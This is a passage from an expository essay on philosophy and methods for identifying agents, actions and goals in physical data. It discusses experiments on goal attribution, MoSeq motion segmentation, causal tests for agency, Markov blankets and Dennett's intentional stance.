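Viewers who could think of no purpose might have just repeated what they saw. To test this, Schachner and Carey asked 62 other people what Tim was keeping secret, which they also could not know. Nobody said that the movements were his secret, and most said that they did not know or that he had none. Thirty of these viewers saw an animation of Tim asleep while a machine pushed him along the same path, and none of them said that he intended the movements.

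In another experiment, Tim held a star and hopped towards a box with a star on it. None of 30 viewers said hopping was the point. When he hopped towards the box and then away again, 10 of 30 said it was.

Viewers seem to treat the movement as the goal when it looks intentional but is not an efficient way to reach anything else. Schachner and Carey explain this with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a goal after someone has observed a movement:

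P(goal | movement) ∝ P(movement | goal) × P(goal)

The goal "slide left, jump, slide right" predicts that movement perfectly. But there is such a goal for every possible movement, so each must have a tiny prior probability. They compare this to a computer that prints either only even numbers or only powers of two, and has just printed 16 and 64. If the numbers run from 2 to 100, there are 50 even numbers and 6 powers of two, so the output is (50/6)², or about 69, times as probable if the computer prints only powers of two. Sorting balls likewise allows few movements, so if Tim makes one of them, sorting balls is a much more probable goal than the movement itself. When no such goal fits, it is reasonable to conclude that the movement itself was the goal.

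The goal that viewers chose also affected what they thought should come next. After sliding left, right and left, Tim could keep up the pattern by sliding right, but the next ball belonged in the left-hand box. Among viewers who took the movement as the goal, 36 of 43 gave answers that fitted the pattern, while 24 of the 26 who saw the balls gave answers that fitted the sorting. A slide to the left would therefore continue the sorting but interrupt the pattern. The experimenters did not ask viewers to mark boundaries, but the two groups would probably have put them in different places.

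### Motifs in the movement of mice

Motion Sequencing, or MoSeq, divides movement without relying on human judgments of what the movement means. Wiltschko, Johnson and colleagues introduced it in *Mapping Sub-Second Structure in Mouse Behavior* (2015). They put a depth camera above a mouse in an open box and recorded the shape of its body 30 times a second. Software cut the mouse out of each image, rotated it to face a standard direction and reduced its posture to about ten numbers. A statistical model then identified short, recurring patterns of movement. This section uses the word "motifs" for these patterns, which MoSeq's users call syllables.

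The model is an autoregressive hidden Markov model. "Autoregressive" means that it predicts each posture from the ones just before, and "hidden" means that nobody observes directly which motif the mouse is in. In its simplest form, the posture *x* at time *t* is

xₜ = A(z)xₜ₋₁ + b(z) + noise

where *z* is the current motif. Each motif has its own *A* and *b*, which describe how posture changes from one frame to the next, so rearing up and turning left have different values. A table gives the probability that each motif will follow each other one. The fitting procedure starts with rough guesses, assigns every frame to a motif, re-estimates each motif from its frames, and repeats this many times. Only afterwards does a person watch clips of a motif and name it "rear" or "left turn".

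A typical motif lasts about a third of a second, and a mouse in an open box uses several dozen. Neuroscientists have found the motifs useful. For example, when Wiltschko and colleagues exposed mice to a chemical found in fox odour, the mice used largely the same motifs in different proportions and a different order, a change that an observer with a stopwatch might have reported only as more freezing.

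But the duration of a motif partly reflects a choice. If the chance of staying in the same motif from one frame to the next is *p*, the motif lasts 1/(1 − p) frames on average. At 30 frames a second, *p* = 0.9 gives a third of a second and *p* = 0.97 gives just over a second. Users adjust *p* with a "stickiness" setting, which makes the model more or less likely to switch motifs. Wiltschko and colleagues chose the setting so that motif durations matched the spacing of abrupt changes in the posture data, which they had found by a separate method. This gives the time scale some independent support, but that method has settings too, and someone interested in foraging trips would want far longer units.

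The number of motifs also depends on the researcher's choices. A less sticky model can divide one long motif into several short ones, and researchers usually ignore motifs below some minimum frequency. The software also rotates the data so that every mouse faces the same way, and leaves out the mouse's position in the box, so walking towards food and walking away from it can count as the same motif.

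Keypoint-MoSeq, a newer version that Weinreb and colleagues published in 2024, works from ordinary video in which other software has tracked points such as the nose, ears and spine. Tracked points jitter even when the animal is still, and the original model tended to register this jitter as rapid switching between motifs, so the new model estimates the true posture and the tracking error separately. Its developers have also applied it to rats and fruit flies. They advise users working with mice to adjust the stickiness until the median motif lasts about 400 milliseconds, so users who follow this advice cannot treat that duration as a finding.

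Costacurta and colleagues (2022) built a model in which each motif can run faster or slower. They found that the original model had stored quick and slow versions of one movement as separate motifs, and that their model fitted the data about equally well with fewer motifs. Goldman held that moving a hand and moving it swiftly are two acts. In these models, the similar question of whether quick and slow versions of a movement are one motif or two depends on whether the researcher's model treats speed as part of what defines a motif.

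### What agreement shows

Viewers partly agree on where the boundaries fall, and some of that agreement arises because experimenters tell them whether to mark large or small units. When Hard and colleagues allowed students to divide a film a fourth time, some added units of nearly 98 seconds and others units of under 5 seconds. The films have no single correct unit size that everybody finds without instructions.

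Most of the viewers were students at American universities watching Americans do familiar things, so they shared expectations as well as a film. To separate the effects of the film and the expectations, researchers have to change one and keep the other the same. When students came to see purposes in the moving shapes, most of the boundaries stayed the same, which suggests that the movement matters most. The skating experts marked more of the coaches' boundaries than novices did in the same film, so knowledge matters too. A plausible reading is that movement limits where people can place boundaries and that expectations help them choose among those places.

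Even perfect agreement about boundaries would not establish that the agent's own acts began and ended there. The people who watched Kwan's skating in reverse agreed well on the boundaries, although no skater had performed the movements they saw. A film of someone waiting patiently for a bus might contain no sudden changes, even though waiting is something she is doing and it ends when the bus comes.

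A recurrent motif is even further from being an act. Breathing and shivering recur but are not acts, and a person may perform an act only once in a lifetime. The same quarter-second turn can be part of fleeing, feeding or exploring. A method that infers boundaries and goals together could use more than repetition, but MoSeq uses only posture. Given many logs like the one from the corridor, a program like MoSeq would probably place boundaries wherever the robot stopped or started, whether it had gone to charge its battery or to work the lamp.

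## How can the agent itself be found in a physical record?

Motion Sequencing's software separates the mouse from the background in each image before dividing its movement into motifs. A record of every particle in the mouse's box would not mark the mouse's boundary, so an observer would have to draw it first.

Besides drawing an outline around the system, an observer has to choose its inputs and outputs, meaning which of the things that cross the boundary count as happening to the system and which count as things it does. A thermostat on a wall takes in the temperature of the air and sends out a signal that turns a heater on or off. It also absorbs sunlight and warms the wall a little. The thermostat looks like a controller if the observer treats the temperature as input and the signal as output, but only like a piece of plastic heated by the sun if the observer chooses the sunlight and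 the warmth instead.

Formal work usually starts after somebody has made these choices. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an interface as two finite sets, A for actions and O for observations, each with at least two members. An agent is then a function that takes any history ending in an observation and gives probabilities for the next action. An environment takes any history ending in an action and gives probabilities for the next observation. The definitions are symmetric, so swapping the sets turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. Formally, the room could be an agent that observes the heater signal and acts by changing the room's temperature.

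There may also be several reasonable places for the boundary. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) recall Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, if a learning program processes images with a neural network, we could count all the network's layers as part of the agent, or only the last few. If we count only the last few, the agent's input is the output of the earlier layers, so the best rule for responding to its input may also be different.

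### Patterns in a Markov chain

Martin Biehl, Takashi Ikegami and Daniel Polani start with a multivariate Markov chain in which no agent is specified. Such a chain is a set of variables that change in time steps, where the probabilities at each step depend only on the step before. One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule. Its "gliders" are clusters of five live cells that travel diagonally across the grid. A glider soon leaves its original cells behind, so an observer who identified it with a fixed set of cells would lose track of it.

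One way to find the agent is to look for spatiotemporal patterns, which specify the values of some variables at some times and ignore the rest. If a robot moves along a corridor of seven cells and we record whether each cell is occupied at each of nine moments, we have 63 variables, and a single trajectory contains 2⁶³ patterns, or about nine quintillion. One is the robot's path. Another is that cell 6 is empty at moment 2 and cell 0 is empty at moment 8.

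To select among these patterns, the three researchers proposed a measure of integration in papers of 2016 and 2017. It divides a pattern *x* into parts x₁, …, xₖ and compares the probability of the whole with the probabilities of the parts:

log₂ [p(x) / (p(x₁) × … × p(xₖ))]

The result is positive if the parts occur together more often than they would by chance. A pattern is completely integrated if the result is positive for every possible division. Suppose two lamps are always on or off together, and are on half the time. The probability that both are on is 1/2, while the product of their separate probabilities is 1/4, so the result is log₂ 2 = 1. If we add an unrelated third lamp that is also on half the time, the probability that all three are on is 1/4. Separating the third lamp from the pair gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the result is zero and the three-lamp pattern is not completely integrated.

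Checking every division soon takes a lot of computation, since even ten variables can be divided in 115,974 ways. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2017) studied the patterns in small chains.

Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, define what it is for such a pattern to act. The chain's own rules already determine what happens, or how probable it is, so no pattern can make anything extra happen. Biehl and Polani therefore compare trajectories. Once an observer has chosen which patterns count as entities, an entity acts at time *t* if there is another possible trajectory in which

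- an entity occupies the same variables at time *t*,
- everything outside the entity is the same at time *t*, and
- the entity is different at time *t* + 1.

Suppose the corridor robot runs program A, which sends it to the socket only if its battery is low. In two possible trajectories, the corridor is the same at moment 1, but the battery is low in one and full in the other. The robot moves to cell 3 if the battery is low and stays in cell 2 if it is full. No one could tell from anything outside the robot at moment 1 which it would do, so the move is an action.

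To define perception, the method keeps the entity's past fixed, varies its surroundings, and groups together the surroundings that give the same probabilities for its next step. Each group is one perception. For a simple thermostat set to 20 °C, rooms at 12 °C and 15 °C are the same perception, because both make it switch the heater on. The definition gives a unique answer only if two entities with the same past never diverge within one trajectory, and a dividing cell seems to break this condition.

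The method takes the variables, time steps and probabilities as given, and computes the integrated patterns, their actions and their perceptions. One trajectory is not enough, because both the measure of integration and the definition of action depend on what could have happened but did not.

This definition of action is also very permissive. If a firework with a hidden fuse counts as an entity, it acts when it explodes, because one with a longer fuse would not have exploded at that moment. Biehl and Polani acknowledge a similar problem with random events. They expect the choice of entities, or a future account of goals, to exclude such cases. But their definitions are largely independent of how entities are chosen, and complete integration is only one way to choose them. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) leaves a similar gap. It traces the causes of actions in simulated agents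 whose parts the researchers had specified beforehand, and notes that a fuller account would have to determine which parts make up the agent.

### Systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would choose a different price if its customers responded differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

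Their test uses a causal model, a set of variables with arrows that show which variables directly affect which others. They pair each ordinary variable with a second one, its *mechanism*, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and sees which others change in response.

In their main example, a mouse in the middle of three squares goes left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

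pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70

and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. If the experimenter changes *q* to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this from repeated trials, the two figures swap and the mouse starts going left. The mechanism behind its choice has responded to the mechanism that places the cheese.

The mouse would also adapt to a change in the ice, but only if its position affected whether it got the cheese. If the cheese arrived at random regardless of where the mouse stood, the mouse would no longer adapt to the ice. Its position is therefore only a means to the cheese, so the method labels the mouse's choice a *decision* and getting the cheese a *utility*, something the agent values for its own sake.

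### A thermostat in a room

Kenton and colleagues also apply their definition to a thermostat. A simple version of the test needs three variables: the room's temperature now, the position of the thermostat's switch, and the room's temperature an hour later. The mechanism behind the switch is the rule "on below 20 °C, otherwise off". The mechanism behind the later temperature includes what the unit wired to the switch does when the switch is on.

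First, the experimenter replaces the heater with a cooler and checks whether the rule for the switch changes. If it does, the experimenter disconnects the switch from the unit and varies what determines the later temperature, for example by opening a window. If the rule still changes, it cannot be adapting for the sake of the switch's effects, because the switch no longer has any.

| Change to the room | Rule of the thermostat alone | Rule of the thermostat with its designers |
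|---|---|---|
| None (the unit heats) | On when cold | On when cold |
| The unit cools instead | On when cold | On when warm |
| Switch disconnected, window open or shut | On when cold | No reason to change it |

With the cooler installed, the thermostat switches on in a cold room and makes it colder. Its rule has not adapted, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But designers who knew that the unit would cool the room would have reversed the rule. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent, with the switch as its decision and the later temperature as its utility. A thermostat that tried both settings and learned which one warmed the room would be an agent on its own.

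The experimenter has to supply the variables, say which of them are mechanisms, and know how to measure and set each one. The method then uses the experimental results to compute the causal arrows, the decisions, the utilities, and which decisions and utilities belong to the same agent. A single trajectory is not enough, because it contains no experiments. Even a complete policy may not be enough. The learning thermostat's policy would show how it adapts, because it learns from its inputs, but the ordinary thermostat's policy would not show what its designers would have done.

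Kenton and colleagues prove that the method gives correct results under assumptions including that agents always choose the best rule for the situation the experimenter has created, and that only the mechanisms of decisions adapt for the sake of their effects. The proof therefore shows that the method can recover agents from a system made up of ideal agents and ordinary causes, not that everything that adapts in this way is an agent. The method can also miscount agents, because if a human and a robot share the same utility, it attributes all their decisions to a single agent.

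### Systems that have stopped adapting

Many systems adapt only during training. On Butlin's account, DQN has goals because it learned which moves lead to reward. But if engineers stopped its training and then reversed the game's controls, DQN would keep making the moves that used to work. Kenton and colleagues would say the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally is not.

They regard this as an insight, since simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them. That helps to explain where the goal came from, but it draws the agent's boundary far beyond what the observer was asking about. For an insect whose reflexes are inherited and fixed, the system that adapts would include many generations of its ancestors, even if the observer only wanted to know what the insect did this morning.

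A trained system can still pass the test if it responds to information about the change. A language model with fixed weights, for example, may stop using a command after receiving a message that the command now deletes files instead of copying them. Kenton and colleagues point out that people pass in much the same way, because it is easy to tell them that their actions will have different consequences.

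### The choice of variables

A further difficulty is that whether a variable counts as a decision or a utility can depend on which other variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint, the thermometer that someone builds from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the reading is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the model omits the blueprint, or the utility if it omits the correctness of the reading.

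These results do not contradict each other, because somebody chose the blueprint to get a certain thermometer, and wanted the thermometer in order to get correct readings. Even the number of agents can depend on how detailed the model is. In a common design for learning systems, an "actor" chooses actions on the advice of a "critic", which predicts the reward for each action. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, one trying to follow the advice and the other trying to predict correctly, while a coarser model contains a single agent that tries to obtain reward.

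MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that Kenton and colleagues never say what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw essentially the same causal model of a mouse and its cheese with or without mechanism variables, and the method finds an agent only in the version that has them. MacDermott and colleagues also consider the method too theoretical to use in practice. Two of them, MacDermott and Tom Everitt, had co-written *Discovering Agents*. Commenting on zac_kenton's Alignment Forum post about that paper, Everitt said that the paper's main value was to clarify concepts, and that it was almost irrelevant whether practical algorithms existed.

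This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it doesn't help someone who has only a physical record. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables they care about and know how to measure and set. Anyone who can follow this advice has already divided the world into things like switches, rooms and mice.

### Markov blankets

A third approach looks for boundaries in statistics. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that screens off the inside of a system from the outside. If *i* stands for the internal variables, *e* for the external ones and *b* for the blanket, then

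p(i, e | b) = p(i | b) p(e | b)

Someone who knows the state of a system's Markov blanket learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside. A thermostat's blanket might consist of the sensor, through which the room affects the device, and the switch, through which the device affects the room.

The idea of a Markov blanket comes from Judea Pearl's work on statistical networks, but Karl Friston's free energy principle made it important in the study of agents. According to this principle, roughly, anything that stays distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were inferring the causes of what reaches it through its blanket.

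In the traditional version, a researcher starts with a set of variables and their joint probabilities once the system has settled into a steady state, then looks for a way to divide the variables into inside, blanket and outside that satisfies the equation. Unlike the other two methods, this one might work with a single trajectory if it is very long and the system is in a steady state, because frequencies over time can then be used to estimate the probabilities. The corridor log covers only nine moments, which is far too few.

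*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) points out that a system can have no direct connection between inside and outside and still lack a blanket. Suppose the thermostat stores yesterday's average temperature, and the walls of the room still hold some of yesterday's heat. The stored average and the walls affect each other only through the sensor and the switch. Yet even when the current states of the sensor and switch are known, the stored average gives further information about how warm the walls are.

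Defenders of the principle answer that this is mainly a problem for small systems. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) argues that blankets, in the appropriate sense, become more common as the number of variables grows, so that essentially all physical systems have them. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) makes the same argument but notes that it relies on "soft" blankets, which do not seal off the inside completely. Soft blankets may also suit a candle flame, whose matter is constantly being replaced.

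If essentially everything has a blanket, however, having one cannot distinguish agents from stones. Defenders can reply that a blanket only marks out a *thing*, and that a further test is needed to identify which things are agents. But one system can have many blankets. There could be one around the thermostat, one around the thermostat and its heater, and one around the whole house, and the equation gives no reason to choose any of them over the others.

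Critics also question whether blankets are real boundaries. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) discusses a distinction by Bruineberg and colleagues between "Pearl blankets", which are tools for working with a model, and "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be, or at least approximate, boundaries in the world. The success of Pearl blankets may make Friston blankets look better supported than they are. *The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that both are the same construct in different mathematical settings, and that one can use the free energy principle purely as a modelling tool. This defends the mathematics, but a boundary in a model depends on which variables the modeller included.

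Finding a Markov blanket may not establish much about what is inside it either. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) show that several published definitions of a Markov blanket are not equivalent, and give a counterexample to the original lemma meant to lead from blankets to inference. They do not conclude that the general idea is worthless.

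### Finding boundaries in data

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) describes an algorithm for finding boundaries in recorded movement. It labels each small element of a system as internal to an object, part of its boundary or part of the environment. The labels can change over time, so the algorithm can track an object that moves through a material or exchanges matter with its surroundings. In simple tests, it correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse and a simulated cell.

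The algorithm answers the objection that Markov blankets cannot handle moving boundaries, and it needs no experiments on the system. But it relies on its users' modelling choices, and it finds objects, such as a burning fuse, without showing which of them are agents.

Other recent work takes the boundary as given. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) divides the world into an internal and an external system that interact only through "ports". The ports form a Markov blanket, but only because the paper specifies them "at the chosen system boundary and scale". *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) starts from an interface of actions and observations and derives the smallest models that best predict each side from the other.

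Separating an agent from its surroundings can be hard even in a mathematical model. *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science* (2025) criticises a common model in which each state is a position of the agent's body in a particular environment. Such a model does not determine what the agent's sensors would register in a different environment, because nothing in it represents the agent separately from the original one.

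Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency depends on a *reference frame*, which includes a boundary, a set of causal variables, and standards for what counts as pursuing a goal and what counts as adapting. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they have not yet formally defined a frame or proved their claim.

Their examples are better evidence that agency depends on the frame than that the choice of frame is arbitrary. A boundary around the left half of the thermostat and a nearby picture would not help anyone predict anything, and Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power might be used to choose between frames. That test would exclude many boundaries but might leave more than one. If an operator steers the corridor robot by radio, a model of the robot alone can predict its movements from the radio signals. A model of the robot and operator together can predict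 them from the battery level, if the operator sends the robot to the socket whenever the battery is low. Both models may predict the trip equally well, but the first describes a robot obeying commands and the second describes a pair keeping the battery charged.

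## When is it right to describe a system as having goals?

Abel and colleagues suggest using predictive power to choose where an agent's boundary lies. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already used prediction to judge whether the system inside the boundary has beliefs and goals. In *True Believers* (1981), he argues that a system has them if treating it as a rational agent yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour.

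### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett calls a strategy for predicting a system a *stance*. To take the *physical stance*, we find out what the system is made of and what is acting on it, then apply the laws of physics. A chemist does this with an unfamiliar material, and so does a cook who predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. To take the *design stance*, we ignore what the system is made of and assume that it will work as designed. We can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone fills the clock with liquid helium, it may no longer work as designed, and we have to return to the physical stance.

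The *intentional stance* treats the system as having beliefs and desires. A prediction takes four steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will do whatever would further its goals if its beliefs were true.

In step 2, Dennett attributes to the system a belief in every truth relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. People in a room could easily compare how many of them wear glasses with how many wear trousers, but they normally have no belief about this because it doesn't interest them. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a lie from someone the person had good reason to trust. For people, step 3 starts with desires for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds desires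 for whatever they believe will help them get these. We assume perfect rationality at first and lower our estimate if we have to.

Suppose the corridor robot's battery is low. It has a gauge, so it ought to believe that the battery is low. It has charged before, so it ought to know that the socket is in cell 5. A robot with work to do ought to want power, so we predict that it will go to cell 5. The prediction doesn't cover its speed or exactly how its wheels will turn.

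Such predictions are often imprecise but still useful. In a typical chess position, a player has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. We might be confident that a stock trader will not buy utilities today, even though nobody can predict her every purchase. Dennett thinks the strategy works to some extent even on clams, thermostats and apple trees, which flower when they "conclude" that it is spring.

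### The lectern

If the strategy works on apple trees, it may work on everything. Dennett imagines someone saying that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

He replies that this gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its belief and desire to fit. But with people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

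This excludes the lectern, but it also seems to make goals depend on what the observer knows. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) describes an awkward case in which physicists floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres assembled themselves into snake-like structures. One structure picked up a plastic bead as a "head", then swam about, absorbed loose spheres and went faster as it grew. Onlookers found it hard not to see a hungry predator, although the physicists could explain the movement by mechanics, electromagnetism and the flow of water.

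A visitor who knows no physics might think of the snake as hunting to help predict that loose spheres will disappear into it, but the physicists do not need that idea. If a system has goals only when we need the intentional stance to predict it, then the snake has goals when the visitor predicts it but not when the physicists do. Beim Graben concludes that the success of the stance is necessary but not sufficient for being a genuine believer. Dennett does not want goals to depend on the observer either. He says anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact.

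### The Martians

Robert Nozick suggested a more extreme case, in which Martians are so good at physics that they can predict everything people do by calculating the paths of particles, including the Dow Jones index's closing figure days in advance. They would see people as engineers see thermostats, so they would seem to have no reason to attribute goals to anyone.

Dennett answers that the Martians would miss a real pattern, one that exists whether or not anyone notices it. Suppose they predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. Countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. The Martians miss the pattern if they do not see that all of these movements are ways of ordering 500 shares.

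He also imagines a prediction contest in which a Martian and a human listen to Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. The caller is bringing the boss home within the hour, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a bag. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating what happens at every junction and near-collision on the way. Because the Martian lacks the intentional stance, the human's success would seem like magic to him.

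McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief‑Goal Psychology*, object that a rolling rock could puzzle the Martian in the same way. A human glances at a slope, sees nothing for the rock to catch on, and predicts that it will cross a line painted halfway down. A Martian who can only simulate every bounce gets the same answer, but cannot understand how the human knew. So the contest shows that the Martian lacks some shortcuts, but not that these shortcuts must involve beliefs and desires.

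The stockbroker is a better example because it concerns which differences in movement matter. That depends on what *would* have happened if his fingers had moved differently, and a record of the actual particles doesn't include this. The Martians know the laws of physics, so they could calculate the effects of other movements and would find that many led to the same sale. But to see what those movements had in common, they would need to describe the sale as well as the particles.

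### Bars and noise

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a general test of whether a pattern is real. He printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The program that generated them was meant to alternate ten black dots with ten white in every row, making five black bars per frame. It added random noise, from 1 per cent in one frame to 50 per cent in another.

Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the bars are fairly clear, a shorter message is enough, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88 …". The mathematician Gregory Chaitin called a series random if nothing shorter than the full list describes it. Following Chaitin, Dennett says a pattern is real if *some* description is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has thought of that description.

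If each dot has a probability *q* of being the wrong colour, the shortest possible list of exceptions takes, on average, about

900 × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)] bits

The description of the bars adds perhaps a few dozen more.

| Frame | Noise | Wrong dots, on average | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 730 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 823 |
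| F | 50% | 450 | 900 |

Describing frame F in terms of bars saves nothing, so by this test the bars are not there, even though the same program produced it and the other frames. The test requires only that a shorter description exist, which matters for frame B. Naming one dot out of 900 takes ten bits, so naming the 90 exceptions one by one would take 900 bits and save nothing, but a better code would need fewer than half as many. Ordinary image files also compress less as noise increases. In an illustration by Tyler Millhouse on the website Geometry Matters, six 65-kilobyte images with increasing noise shrink to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes.

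More than one pattern can pass the test. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to do more work. Both can get rich, so if Brown says that his pattern is more real, Jones can reply that his own pattern also wins money.

Dennett moves from dots to goals using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. In principle, a huge arrangement of cells could be a computer that plays chess against itself. Someone who knew this could predict the next move by looking for a good one, without calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps.

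Describing the system as playing chess mainly saves work. The Game of Life is deterministic, so the starting position and the rule already describe the whole game, and knowing about chess adds no information. The chess description might still be shorter than a full list of every cell at every step, which is all Dennett's test requires. But a shorter description isn't always quicker to use. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) also argues that the practice of data science complicates Dennett's view of high-level models as compressed descriptions of fine detail, and weakens the usual case for real patterns.

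### Which comes first, the act or the goal?

Everyone can agree on which dots are black in one of Dennett's frames, but we usually use the intentional stance to predict acts, such as "he will come home by car" or "she will take the knight". To check such a prediction, we have to recognise certain movements as coming home or taking a knight. So we seem to need act descriptions before we can use the stance, though we had hoped to find those descriptions in the physical record.

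Dennett's later example shows the difficulty. He compares two interpretations of a woman called Ella to two versions of a noisy picture, and says that the dots now stand for beliefs and the like, not for bits of bodily motion. This means that somebody must already have interpreted her movements.

Attributing beliefs and desires involves a separate circle. To work out which truths Ella would bother to learn, we need to know what she wants, and to work out what she wants as a means, we need to know what she believes. Dennett accepted this in an early essay, writing that "the circularity of these interlocking specifications is no accident" (quoted by beim Graben). With people, we can begin from familiar desires, such as those for food and comfort. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a 2021 post by jbkjr on the forum LessWrong, points out that we cannot assume an AI system has any of these desires,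 which makes it harder to know where to begin.

A prediction that does not mention acts can still depend on interpreting physical events as acts. In the contest over Mrs Gardner's telephone call, the human predicts that a large metal vehicle with rubber tyres will stop in the drive, which a camera could check. To make this prediction, the human has to interpret the sounds from the kitchen as a conversation about coming home, then translate "coming home" back into the movement of a vehicle.

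A better reply is that we can work out the acts and the goal together, without settling either first, and judge them by their joint success. Dennett says that for the chess computer we need an interpretation scheme, which tells us which patterns of cells count as which moves. We use the scheme to read the position, work out a good move, and then apply the scheme in reverse to predict which cells will switch on. If we have the wrong scheme, the game will probably look like nonsense and the predictions will fail.

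Dennett's test then suggests a condition, though he does not state it in this form:

length of scheme + length of beliefs and goals + length of exceptions < length of record

We have to count the length of the scheme, or we could make any description look short by moving its detail into the scheme. Dennett makes a similar point about naming his frames A to F. The message "F" looks short, but a system with a name for every possible frame would need names up to 900 bits long. In the same way, a scheme that lists separately what each movement counts as will be about as long as the record.

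Dennett compares the observer to a cryptographer, and codes show when joint fitting works, since a codebreaker has to work out the key and the message together. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter always stands for the same other letter. There are 26! possible keys, so identifying one takes about 88 bits. English is so repetitive that each letter of a message provides about 3.2 of those bits, so roughly 28 letters (88 ÷ 3.2) should leave only one sensible reading. But if the key changes at random with every letter, any message of the right length is a possible reading. An observer who can decide afresh at each moment what a movement counts as is in the same position.

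We can try this on the corridor robot with a thousand runs, in which the battery is low half the time and, independently, the lamp is off half the time. One observer counts contact with the socket as charging and supposes that the robot's goal is to keep its battery charged. Another counts switching on the lamp as lighting the corridor and supposes that the goal is light. If the robot runs program A, which sends it out only when the battery is low, the first observer correctly predicts whether it will set out in all thousand runs, while the second is right in about five hundred, which is no better than chance. This comparison doesn't require anyone to know beforehand that the trips were for charging. If the robot runs program B, which always makes the trip, "it always goes" is a simpler account than either observer's, and there is no more reason to attribute goals to the robot than to the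 lectern.

So the circle need not be vicious, but the result still depends on the observer's choices. Somebody chose to test sockets and lamps, and nobody could search every possible scheme for describing a record of particles. The result also depends on what we want to predict. We can know that a car will be in the drive and still know almost nothing about how its atoms will vibrate, so in a record of every particle, nearly everything would be an exception. Even for program A, the rule "go to cell 5 if the gauge is low" predicts the trips just as well without mentioning a goal.

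### What behaviour would have to be like

In *Cognitive ethology*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1983) replies to Dennett's advice to researchers on animal behaviour. He complains that Dennett left out the difficult part, a theory of what behaviour must be like to manifest beliefs and desires. Without one, he says, the intentional stance only expresses a liking for a way of talking, "a kind of dim poetry".

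His own proposal begins with facts about an animal's situation. He calls an animal *a*/G when its situation and build ensure that if it does *a* soon, it will reach G shortly afterwards. For example, an animal near a tree with fruit in it might be climb/eat, where *a* is climbing and G is eating. As a first attempt, we could say that G is the animal's goal if it does *a* whenever it is *a*/G and able to do *a*.

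No real animal would meet this condition. Bennett could decide to feed an animal only if it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession, and the animal would not do this unless he somehow told it about the arrangement. He therefore changes the condition to require that the animal do *a* whenever it *registers* that it is *a*/G. He takes belief to be a more demanding kind of registration.

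Bennett also gives a rule for choosing between explanations. Suppose an animal seems to have the goal of escaping from leopards. If in every case it is just making one kind of muscle movement in response to the smell of a certain chemical, we should stop describing its behaviour as escape. The goal is worth mentioning only if it covers a class of events that no single mechanical rule covers. We could test this by letting the animal see a leopard without smelling it, or by blocking its usual way out. If it still gets away, perhaps after a few trials, attributing the goal helps us predict behaviour that the mechanical rule misses.

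By this standard, a robot running program A has no goal, because one rule about the gauge accounts for all its trips. There would be a stronger case for attributing a goal to a robot that drove round obstacles and found another socket if the first was dead.

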